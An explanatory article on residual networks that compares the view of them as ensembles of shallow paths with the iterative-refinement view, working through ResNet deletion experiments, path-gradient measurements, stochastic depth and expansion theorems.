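# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths and as iterative refinement

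## What does a residual connection do, and what was depth expected to do?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The design dates from 2015, when it allowed researchers to train image classifiers with more than a hundred layers. Most large networks now use it, including the transformers behind current language models. *mHC* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls residual connections ubiquitous. The change in arithmetic is tiny, but researchers have disagreed since 2016 about how it affects what a single layer does.

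### A layer with and without the addition

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vector through a series of functions, the layers. Write $h_l$ for the vector that reaches layer $l$, and $f_l$ for the function that the layer computes, typically a multiplication by a matrix of learned weights followed by some simple nonlinear step. In a plain network, the next layer receives the result and nothing else:

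$$h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l)$$

A residual block computes the same kind of function and then adds the old vector back in:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

The route that carries $h_l$ around the function unchanged is the residual connection, or skip connection. The added part, $f_l(h_l)$, is the block's update.

Suppose $h_l = (3, 1)$ and the function turns any pair $(a, b)$ into $(0.1b, -0.2a)$, so $f_l(h_l) = (0.1, -0.6)$. A plain layer passes on only $(0.1, -0.6)$, while a residual block adds this to its input and passes on $(3.1, 0.4)$. If every weight is zero, the plain layer outputs $(0, 0)$, but the residual block outputs $(3, 1)$, its input unchanged. A plain layer would have to learn weights that copy its input to do the same.

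### Why very deep plain networks trained badly

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's error. It uses gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. The training procedure computes them backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the signal by that layer's derivative. If 20 layers each compute $f(h) = 0.05h$ on a single number, a plain network multiplies the signal by $0.05^{20}$, about $10^{-26}$, on the way back through them. This shrinkage is called the vanishing gradient problem. Derivatives well above one cause the opposite problem, exploding gradients. With residual connections, each layer in the example computes $h + 0.05h$ instead, so the factor is $1.05^{20}$, about 2.7.

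By 2015 that was no longer the whole trouble. Better starting weights and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from a batch of examples, had largely tamed vanishing gradients. Deeper plain networks still did worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted how often the network's top guess was wrong:

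| Layers | Plain network, error (%) | Residual network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The deeper plain network also had higher error on the training images, so overfitting cannot explain the result. It did not lack capacity either, because copying the 18 trained layers and having the 16 extra ones pass their input through unchanged would make the 34-layer network perform exactly as well as the shallow one. Training failed to find a solution this good.

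The reason for the failure was less clear. Kaiming He and colleagues checked that gradients in their plain networks had healthy sizes, thought vanishing gradients an unlikely cause, and left the question open. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proposed that the problem was how gradients vary from one input to another. They proved that in a plain network with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. At 24 layers the correlation is less than one part in 16 million, and the gradients look like white noise, so knowing that a weight change helps with one input doesn't help predict its effect on another. With both residual connections and batch normalization, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, to about 0.1 at 100 layers. With residual connections but no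 normalization, the decay is again exponential, as $(3/4)^L$. The proof covers networks at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the effect on training an open problem.

### Highway networks and ResNets

The first feedforward design to get past the obstacle at scale had gates. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, borrowed an idea from LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, and gave each layer a learned mixture of new and old:

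$$y = H(x) \cdot T(x) + x \cdot (1 - T(x))$$

Here $H(x)$ is the ordinary layer and $T(x)$ is a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. At 0 the layer copies its input, and at 1 it behaves like a plain layer. Training starts with the gates near 0, so an untrained highway network mostly copies its input. The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compared plain and highway networks on handwritten digits at 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers. Plain networks did well at 10 and 20 layers but much worse at 50 and 100. Highway networks did about equally well at every depth, and at 100 layers they beat plain networks of similar size by more than two orders of magnitude. In pilot runs, training did not stall even with more than 1,000 layers.

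The residual network, or ResNet, introduced by Microsoft Research in December 2015, removed the gates. If the ideal output for input $x$ is some $\mathcal{H}(x)$, the block only has to learn the difference $\mathcal{H}(x) - x$, called the residual. As the table above shows, going from 18 to 34 layers now helped. Kaiming He and colleagues went on to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet and won that year's ImageNet classification contest with a combination of six networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they trained a 1,202-layer network to below 0.1% error on its training images. It still did worse on new images than their best 110-layer network, with 7.93% error against 6.43%, which they attributed to overfitting.

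A follow-up by the same team explains more of the mechanism. Apply the residual formula again and again, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, did, and the last vector turns out to be the first one plus every update along the way:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

In a plain network, ignoring nonlinear steps, the last vector is instead the input multiplied by a long product of matrices. Residual connections change the gradient in the same way, adding a "1 +" to its formula. This term carries the signal from the output back to any layer without passing through any weights. This holds exactly only if the skip route contains nothing but additions. The original ResNet did not meet this condition because it applied a nonlinear step after each addition. The 2016 version moved that step inside the block.

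The same paper tested how much it matters that skip connections pass the signal unchanged, using a 110-layer network with 54 blocks and a baseline error of 6.61%. Without the skip connections, the network failed, with an error above 20%. Halving both the skip signal and the update in every block gave an error of 12.35%. After 54 halvings, less than $10^{-16}$ of the direct signal remains.

### What depth was expected to do

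Most researchers already had a theory of what the layers compute. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, call it the representation view: each layer takes the previous layer's description of the input and builds a new, more abstract one. In an image classifier, early layers detect edges, later ones basic shapes, and the last ones whole objects. They trace the idea to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on the visual system. Visualizations of convolutional networks supported it, showing features that grew more abstract with depth. The ResNet's inventors also held this view, and credited their gains in object detection to "extremely deep representations".

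On this view, removing a single layer should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. If layer 19 produces a new representation, the weights of layer 20 fit only that representation. Without layer 19, layer 20 would receive the output of layer 18, in which the same position in the vector stands for something else. Layer 20's output would then be meaningless, and every later layer would compound the error. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that plain networks do collapse this way, but ResNets lose little accuracy.

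Experiments on highway networks had already hinted that a trained network may not need every layer. Srivastava and colleagues took trained 50-layer networks and forced one layer at a time to copy its input. On handwritten digits, removing any one of layers 15 to 45 in this way made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 object classes, removing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance. They interpreted this as a sign that the easier task left many layers idle, which is compatible with the representation view. Greff and colleagues point out that removal results conflict only with the assumption that each layer adds a new level of abstraction. Whatever such tests show, a weaker form of the view remains possible, in which each level spans many layers.

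### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Most of the later evidence comes from language models, whose layers have more parts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding $h_0$. A transformer layer then applies two residual blocks in a row, an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer:

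$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$h'_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h'_l + m_l$$

Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, which in a language model are only the earlier ones. The MLP, a small two-step network, works on each token's vector separately. The whole layer's update is $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$.

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The classic version, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, $(3, 1)$ and $(30, 10)$ both become $(1, -1)$. A sublayer's input therefore doesn't depend on the length of the original vector, which matters because that vector tends to grow from layer to layer.

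The equations above normalize only the input to each sublayer and leave the running total $h_l$ as it is, an arrangement called pre-normalization. The original transformer of 2017 normalized after each addition, which rescaled the total itself and made training delicate. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that such a network starts out with large gradients near its output and needs a warm-up period of very small training steps. Warm-up raised a German-to-English translation model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 8.45 to about 34. Pre-normalized transformers reached comparable results without warm-up. The usual reason for preferring them, given in *KiteNorm* (2026), is that the skip route stays uninterrupted from end to end. Current language models predominantly use pre-normalization, according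 to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, usually with a simpler normalization that skips the subtraction of the mean.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all sublayers so far. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers of two sublayers each, adds 192 outputs to the embedding. The stream itself does no processing. Each sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later sublayer cancels it by adding its negative.

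After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

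Experiments on these models often use two measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i / Q_i)$, which is zero when the two agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the small example at the start, the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.98 for the residual block and −0.16 for the plain layer.

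### The open question about depth

Developers have begun to change the residual addition itself, which hardly anyone had touched for a decade. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several residual streams and mix them at each step, with a constraint that keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists a 78-layer model from Tencent with four such streams. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, replaces the equal-weight sum with a weighted one, so that each layer can draw more on some earlier outputs than on others.

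The motive is a suspicion that standard models waste layers. Wang and colleagues kept a model at about 400 million parameters while making it deeper and narrower. With ordinary pre-normalization, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782. With full Attention Residuals, the same change lowered it from 2.751 to 2.718. The differences and the models are small, but doubling the depth did not improve the standard design.

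Two accounts of residual networks try to explain what a network does with its depth. On the ensemble view, a residual network behaves like many shallower networks whose outputs are combined, because the signal can pass through or around every block. On the iterative refinement view, successive layers improve an estimate of the same quantity instead of each computing a new kind of representation.

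## In what sense is a residual network a collection of shallow paths?

The ensemble view starts from algebra. Veit and colleagues substituted the formula for a residual block into itself until only the input $h_0$ remained, and called the result the unraveled view. With three blocks this takes two substitutions:

$$h_3 = h_2 + f_2(h_2)$$
$$h_3 = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2\big(h_1 + f_1(h_1)\big)$$
$$h_3 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big) + f_2\Big(h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)\Big)$$

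A signal going from $h_0$ to $h_3$ can go through or around each of the three blocks, which makes eight possible paths. A string of bits identifies each path. For example, 101 goes through the first and third blocks and skips the second. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks of two layers each, so it has about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths. A plain network has only one path through its layers.

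The paths are easiest to see when each block just multiplies a single number, by $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn:

$$h_3 = (1+a)(1+b)(1+c)\,h_0 = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc)\,h_0$$

There are eight terms, one for each path. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the sum can't be split into one term per path, because $f_2(u+v)$ is generally not $f_2(u) + f_2(v)$. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, pointed out that the expansion of $h_3$ above has only four separate terms, and that their number grows by one with each block instead of doubling. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, use derivatives to recover a path-like series for nonlinear blocks, though its terms are no longer simple chains of blocks. So in the forward direction a path is a route through a diagram and has no output of its own, which is one of several objections to the word "ensemble".

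The number of paths that go through exactly $k$ of $n$ blocks is $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of ways to choose $k$ blocks. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses. With 54 blocks, one path goes through all of them and 54 paths go through a single block each. The average path goes through 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

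Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, use this average path length as a measure of depth, which they call effective depth. For ResNets, they approximate it by the midpoint between the lengths of the shortest and longest paths. They trained eight image classifiers of three designs on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with effective depth and 0.94 with the number of layers, but eight networks are too few to show which measure predicts accuracy better. The average also gives every path the same weight, even those that contribute little.

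### Deleting and shuffling blocks

If the paths work like separate networks, losing some of them should do limited damage. Veit and colleagues tested this on trained networks, without further training. They deleted a block by removing its function and keeping the skip connection, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$. They mainly tested a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, a plain convolutional design, with layers of equal width so that they could remove any one of them.

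Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, or about 90% error on ten classes. Deleting a single block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where error rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, though deleting its resolution-changing blocks did somewhat more damage. Deleting a block removes half of the ResNet's paths, but the VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

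They then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. They took this as a sign of an ensemble, since the accuracy of a group of voting networks also changes gradually as networks are removed. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper has one in a million, apparently a slip). Error was then around 20%, more than triple the intact network's error of about 6%, though Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance. Performance dropped severely with 20 blocks deleted.

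Shuffling is a stranger kind of damage because it puts late blocks before early ones, creating paths that never existed in training. Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks, excluding those that change the resolution. They measured the order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of blocks is in its original order and falls as more pairs are reversed. The error again rose smoothly as tau fell. If the representation view were right, the network should have failed at the first swap. Researchers later applied both kinds of damage to transformers.

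### How much gradient each path carries

Gradients do split exactly into paths, even when the blocks are nonlinear. For a given input, each block has a fixed derivative, a matrix $J_l$. The gradient at the input is the gradient at the output multiplied by $(I + J_l)$ for every block, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying out these brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one for each path, as in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

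Veit and colleagues measured these terms one at a time. They sent a batch of images forward through the whole trained network of 54 blocks. In the backward pass, they picked $k$ blocks at random and passed the gradient only through the functions of those blocks and only through the skip connections of the others. The gradient that reached the input was therefore that of a single path of length $k$. They took 1,000 samples for each length and found that the size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with length.

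Each long path carries little gradient, but the number of paths increases with length up to 27 blocks. Veit and colleagues calculated the total gradient for each length by multiplying the average gradient of one path by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

The earlier example of 20 blocks with $f(h) = 0.05h$ shows how this happens. Of the total factor of about 2.65, the path that skips every block contributes 1, the 20 paths of length one together contribute 1, the 190 of length two contribute 0.475, and the 1,140 of length three contribute about 0.14. The most common length is ten, but the 184,756 paths of that length together contribute only about 0.00000002. In general, if every block multiplies the gradient by $a$, the paths of length $k$ together contribute $\binom{n}{k}a^k$,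 which is largest when $k$ is near $n \cdot a/(1+a)$. With 54 blocks and $a = 0.25$, the largest contribution comes from paths of about 11 blocks, and paths of 5 to 17 blocks, the range that Veit and colleagues measured, account for 97% of the total.

Their multiplication adds up the magnitudes of the path gradients as if they all pointed the same way. A million vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a vector of length about 1,000. If path gradients partly cancel in this way, the path lengths with the most paths lose the most, and short paths contribute an even larger share of the gradient than the multiplication gives them.

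Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid the vanishing gradient problem by having short paths, not by preserving the gradient through their whole depth. Zaeemzadeh, Rahnavard and Shah (2018), in *Norm-Preservation*, present their result as contradicting this, but the two findings are compatible. They proved that, for a broad class of target functions, a residual network can represent the function while keeping the gradient nearly the same size across every block, and that the possible change per block shrinks as the network gets deeper. In the example with 20 blocks, the skip connections carry the gradient, so the total changes by only 5% per block even though the gradient along any long path practically vanishes.

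According to De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, batch normalization is why the blocks pass on so little compared with their skip connections, an effect Veit and colleagues saw without identifying its cause. In an untrained network with normalization inside each block, every update has a variance of about 1, and these variances add up along the skip route. The input to block $\ell$ therefore has a variance of about $\ell$, so the update supplies only $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance of the block's output. Over 54 blocks these shares sum to 3.6, so if each path is weighted by its share of the variance, the average path at the start of training goes through fewer than four blocks. Without normalization, each update would have as much variance as the input it is added to, and the average path would go through half the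 blocks.

De and Smith checked this explanation by removing batch normalization and multiplying each update by a learned number. When that number started at 0, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% with batch normalization. When it started at 1, training failed even at 100 layers.

How much short paths dominate depends on the network's design and probably on how long it has trained. Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement and found much weaker gradients on long paths in ResNets of 101, 110 and 152 layers. The gradients of short and long paths were more alike in a wider network they designed with fewer blocks. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue from a simplified mathematical model that the dominant path length starts below half the depth and grows during training, as the scale factors in batch normalization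 increase. Veit and colleagues measured a fully trained network. If Littwin and Wolf are right, its effective paths were even shorter earlier in training.

### Training with only some of the blocks

If long paths contribute almost no gradient, a network should train just as well without them. Veit and colleagues tested this by retraining the 54-block network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch. No path was longer than 23 blocks, and the average length was 11.5, in the middle of the effective range. The retrained network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained with all its blocks, a difference that is not statistically significant.

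The procedure closely resembles stochastic depth, which *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) had introduced a few months earlier to make very deep networks easier to train. For each training batch, every block is kept with some probability and otherwise passes its input on unchanged. This probability falls linearly from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last, because later blocks rely on the simple features that early ones extract. A network with 54 blocks trains with about 40 of them on average. At test time, the network uses all the blocks and multiplies each block's update by the probability that the block was kept during training.

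Huang and colleagues found that stochastic depth lowered the CIFAR-10 error of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.41% to 5.25% and cut training time by about a quarter. It also lowered the error of the 1,202-layer ResNet, which had done worse than the 110-layer one, from 6.67% to 4.91%. On ImageNet, the error was 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% with normal training, so there was no gain. They offer two reasons for the improvements: gradients in the early layers are stronger, which they confirmed by measurement, and the procedure in effect trains an ensemble of networks of different depths.

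Dropping blocks at random can by itself improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the error rates in the retraining test could have been similar because this gain offset a loss from the missing long paths. The test still shows that training can reach the usual accuracy without any gradient from paths of more than 23 blocks.

Veit and colleagues also wrote that short paths "still seem necessary" for training very deep networks, but Zhang, Botev and Martens later trained a 50-layer network with neither skip connections nor normalization in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022). It reached 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.6% for the matching ResNet. They adjusted the nonlinear step in each layer so that the untrained network transforms similarities between inputs much as an untrained ResNet would. The gap was wider at 101 layers, 75.9% against 77.6%. These results depended on K-FAC, a more elaborate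 training algorithm than the usual stochastic gradient descent, with which the 50-layer network reached only 72.3%.

### Which paths survive a deletion

The effective path lengths suggest a reason why a ResNet tolerates deletions. A path of length $x$ survives the deletion of $d$ blocks only if all of its $x$ blocks are among the $n-d$ that remain. The surviving fraction is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}$$

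For the network with 54 blocks, this gives:

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Deletion destroys a larger share of long paths than of short ones. After ten deletions, about 10% of the paths of length ten are left, but only about 0.04% of those of length 27. Veit and colleagues argue that the network keeps working because many of the short paths remain, and those are the ones that matter. This pattern fits their experiments, including the severe drop at 20 deletions. But the formula only counts paths, and linking that count to accuracy is an assumption.

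The same count can't explain why some deletions do far more harm than others. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, skipped many blocks at once in 110-layer ResNets. With 37 of the 54 blocks gone, accuracy differed by almost 50 percentage points between the best and the worst choice of blocks, even though every choice leaves the same number of paths of each length. Accuracy must therefore depend a great deal on what the particular blocks compute.

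Korol and colleagues also found a larger benefit from stochastic depth than Veit and colleagues had. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one, mainly at the resolution-changing blocks. But deleting a single block barely affects an ordinary ResNet, so there was little room for improvement. When Korol and colleagues skipped many blocks, networks trained with stochastic depth kept far more of their accuracy on average than ordinary ones. By choosing the blocks that mattered least when removed individually, they could skip 20 blocks of such a network on CIFAR-10 and lose 0.23 percentage points of accuracy.

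### Short gradients and the trained function

Path gradients describe how training adjusts the weights. They don't imply that the trained network computes its answers in chains of 5 to 17 blocks. The 50th block's input contains the updates of all 49 earlier blocks, whether or not any gradient flows back through a chain that long.

Wu and colleagues consider a network of two blocks in which the gradient vanishes on its way back through the function of the second block. The first block then learns only through its direct connection to the output, as though the second didn't exist. But the second block still takes the first one's output as part of its input, and its weights adapt to that output. The finished network therefore computes a chain of two steps, although no useful gradient passed through both during training. Wu and colleagues say such a network is not fully trained end to end, and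 doubt that the extra features it gains are as good as those of a network that is.

The deletion experiments test the trained function more directly. They show that the network usually still picks the right class when a single block is removed, but not that the blocks work independently. A later block may well use an earlier update and still work without it, if that update is small compared with the rest of the later block's input. The output can also change without affecting the error rate, which measures only whether the top guess is right.

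Building a shallow network of the same size also tests whether the depth is needed. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block and 1.7 million weights, as many as the 110-layer ResNet. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the deep network. This shows that a shallow network can do the task about as well, though the deep one may do it differently. An 8-layer version with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%.

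## Is that collection really an ensemble?

In an ordinary ensemble, several models learn the same task separately, and the ensemble averages their predictions or lets them vote. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each of $M$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

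Ten models with unrelated errors cut the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.9, they only cut it to 91%.

The paths of a residual network overlap heavily. In the 110-layer ResNet, they all draw on the same 1.7 million weights, and two paths picked at random have on average 13.5 blocks in common, half the length of an average path. The paths also train jointly. An ordinary ensemble trains each member on its own loss, but a ResNet's loss depends only on the combined output. If the target is 1, two paths can contribute 5 and −4, which add up to the right answer even though each is far from it.

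Veit and colleagues conceded that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". They based the comparison on how smoothly accuracy fell as they deleted blocks, but this is a weak criterion. Any network whose blocks each make a small change to a running total should degrade gradually under this test, whatever those blocks compute. The ResNet entry that won the ImageNet contest also combined six networks, which would have gained almost nothing if each network already averaged quadrillions of independent members.

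### A two-block example

Even a sum over paths is exact only for linear blocks. Take two blocks that act on a single number $y$, with $f_1(y) = 0.5y$ and $f_2(y) = y^2$. At $y = 1$, the first block passes on 1.5, so the second block's update is

$$f_2(y + f_1(y)) = 1.5^2 = 2.25$$

If the signal split into one path around the first block and one path through it, the update would be

$$f_2(y) + f_2(f_1(y)) = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25$$

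The missing 1 is the cross term $2 \cdot y \cdot f_1(y)$. It arises because the second block receives both signals together, so neither path produces it alone.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn derived a series that includes such cross terms. They multiply each block's function by a factor $\lambda$, so that block $i$ computes $z + \lambda F_i(z)$. If $z$ is the vector that enters the first of $n$ blocks, the last block's output is

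$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The zeroth-order term is the input itself, as if the network had no blocks. The first-order term adds up the outputs of $n$ one-block networks, each applied to the original input. The second-order term has one entry for each pair of blocks, or 1,431 entries in a 54-block network. Each entry describes how the earlier block's update changes the later block's output.

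The second-order term contains a derivative, $F_j'(z)$, because block $j$ receives $z$ plus a small change, $\lambda F_i(z)$, and its output changes by roughly its derivative at $z$ times that change. The plain composition $F_j(F_i(z))$ would instead evaluate block $j$ at $F_i(z)$ alone, an input it never receives in the network. The derivative term and the composition agree when block $j$ is linear, but they can differ enormously in a pre-normalized transformer, because normalization would enlarge even a tiny update to standard size if it were the block's whole input.

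For the two blocks above, the series is $1 + 1.5\lambda + \lambda^2 + 0.25\lambda^3$. The coefficient of $\lambda^2$ is the slope of $f_2$ at 1, which is 2, times the first update, 0.5. This is the cross term missing from the sum over paths.

The first few orders are a good approximation when all the updates together barely move $z$, compared with the distance over which the blocks' functions curve. The theorem gives no guarantee at $\lambda = 1$, the value in an ordinary ResNet. Depth makes this worse, because order $k$ has roughly $n^k/k!$ terms. Suppose that 54 blocks each compute $F(h) = 0.25h$. Together they multiply the input by:

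| Factor $\lambda$ | Orders 0 to 2 only | All orders |
|---|---|---|
| $1/54$ | 1.281 | 1.283 |
| $1/\sqrt{54}$ | 4.49 | 6.09 |
| $1$ | 104 | 171,000 |

Updates in a real network partly cancel, so its output grows much less than this. But the first three orders omit whatever the network computes in chains of three or more blocks, and those chains could be a deep network's advantage over an ensemble of shallow ones. The theorem also assumes a linear output step, which excludes the final normalization in a transformer.

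Dherin and Munn used the series to choose $\lambda$. A factor of $1/n$ turns the first-order sum into an average and keeps each order from growing with depth. They trained convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10 with this factor and with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and measured accuracy in percent:

| Network | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$, batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
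| $\lambda = 1$, no normalization | 85.2 | failed | failed |
| $\lambda = 1/n$, no normalization | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, no normalization | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

The factors $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ both make very deep networks trainable without normalization, but $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives better accuracy. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ too strongly suppresses the higher-order terms, in which several blocks build on one another. If they are right, the network needs those terms, and an average of one-block networks would not be enough.

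Their count of terms implies that the output should still grow with depth under $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling, but training stays stable. This is probably because the terms partly cancel, which the count ignores. If the terms point in unrelated directions, those of order $k$ have a combined size of about $1/\sqrt{k!}$ at any depth.

Dherin and Munn describe greater depth as mathematically equivalent to a larger ensemble. But in their results, going from 10 to 100 layers with batch normalization lowered accuracy by one percentage point, whereas adding members rarely hurts an ordinary ensemble. They used a basic training recipe with a constant learning rate, so better tuning might change this result.

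### A mix that changes during training

Littwin and Wolf based their claim that the dominant paths get longer during training on mathematics from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In their model, paths through $r$ of a network's $p$ layers have a weight proportional to

$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\beta^r$$

where $\beta$ grows with the overall scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, almost all the weight falls on lengths near $p \cdot \beta/(1+\beta)$. That is 9% of the depth for $\beta = 0.1$, a third for $\beta = 0.5$ and two thirds for $\beta = 2$. With a common choice of starting weights, $\beta$ is below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at first. Once short paths have learned what they can, the gradient from longer ones takes over and pushes the scale up, which gives long paths still more weight.

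Littwin and Wolf's model treats the inputs to different paths as independent, but they acknowledge that this and their other simplifying assumptions do not hold. Their experimental evidence is also indirect. When they trained a 10-layer network on artificial data, the scale factors of batch normalization grew as predicted, but they did not measure the contributions of paths of different lengths. In the trained ResNet of Veit and colleagues, most of the gradient still came from paths much shorter than half the network's depth, so any shift toward longer paths must have been limited.

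Littwin and Wolf also write that a ResNet is not a real ensemble, because its members depend on each other. They add that a collection of shallow networks would not explain why deep ResNets are more accurate than actual ensembles of standard networks. They attribute the extra capacity to the growing share of long paths.

### Jet expansions

The Residual Expansion Theorem approximates every block around the same point, the original input. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) allows a different point for each path. A jet is a Taylor series cut off at a chosen order and treated as a function. When a block receives a sum of signals, the paper approximates the block around each signal separately and takes a weighted average of the results. Repeating this at every block splits a network of $L$ blocks into $2^L$ paths from input to output, plus a remainder.

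In the two-block example, the second block receives $1 + 0.5$. A straight-line approximation of $f_2$ around 1 gives an update of 2, and one around 0.5 gives 1.25. With equal weights, the average is 1.625, and the remainder is 0.625 because the true update is 2.25. With all the weight on the first approximation, the remainder shrinks to 0.25, but the path through both blocks then contributes nothing to this update. How much a path contributes therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of weights.

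A later version of the work, *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026), states that the split is always exact for linear networks, from the first order on. It can also be exact for networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, if the weights change with the input. In general, the remainder need not vanish even at high orders, and Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to rewrite a computation, not to approximate it.

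The remainder can still be small in practice. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the logits of three older language models, including GPT-2, from one term per block. Over 100 sentences, the average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real logits ranged from about 0.85 to 1. However, cosine similarity ignores differences in vector length, and in some runs they fitted the weights to each input.

Individual paths also specialize. In Llama-2-7B, paths through MLPs 6 and 18 both promote the ending "-ing". Removing the first lowered its logit by 14.6, and removing the second lowered it by 9.7. These MLPs supply parts of an answer, whereas each member of an ordinary ensemble attempts the whole task.

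### Putting the functions side by side

An early attempt to test the ensemble view built networks with more functions and less depth. In Abdi and Nahavandi's *Multi-Residual Networks*, each block adds the outputs of $k$ functions that all read the same input:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l^1(h_l) + \dots + f_l^k(h_l)$$

They took the close match between their 14-layer network, with ten functions per block, and the 110-layer ResNet as support for the ensemble view.

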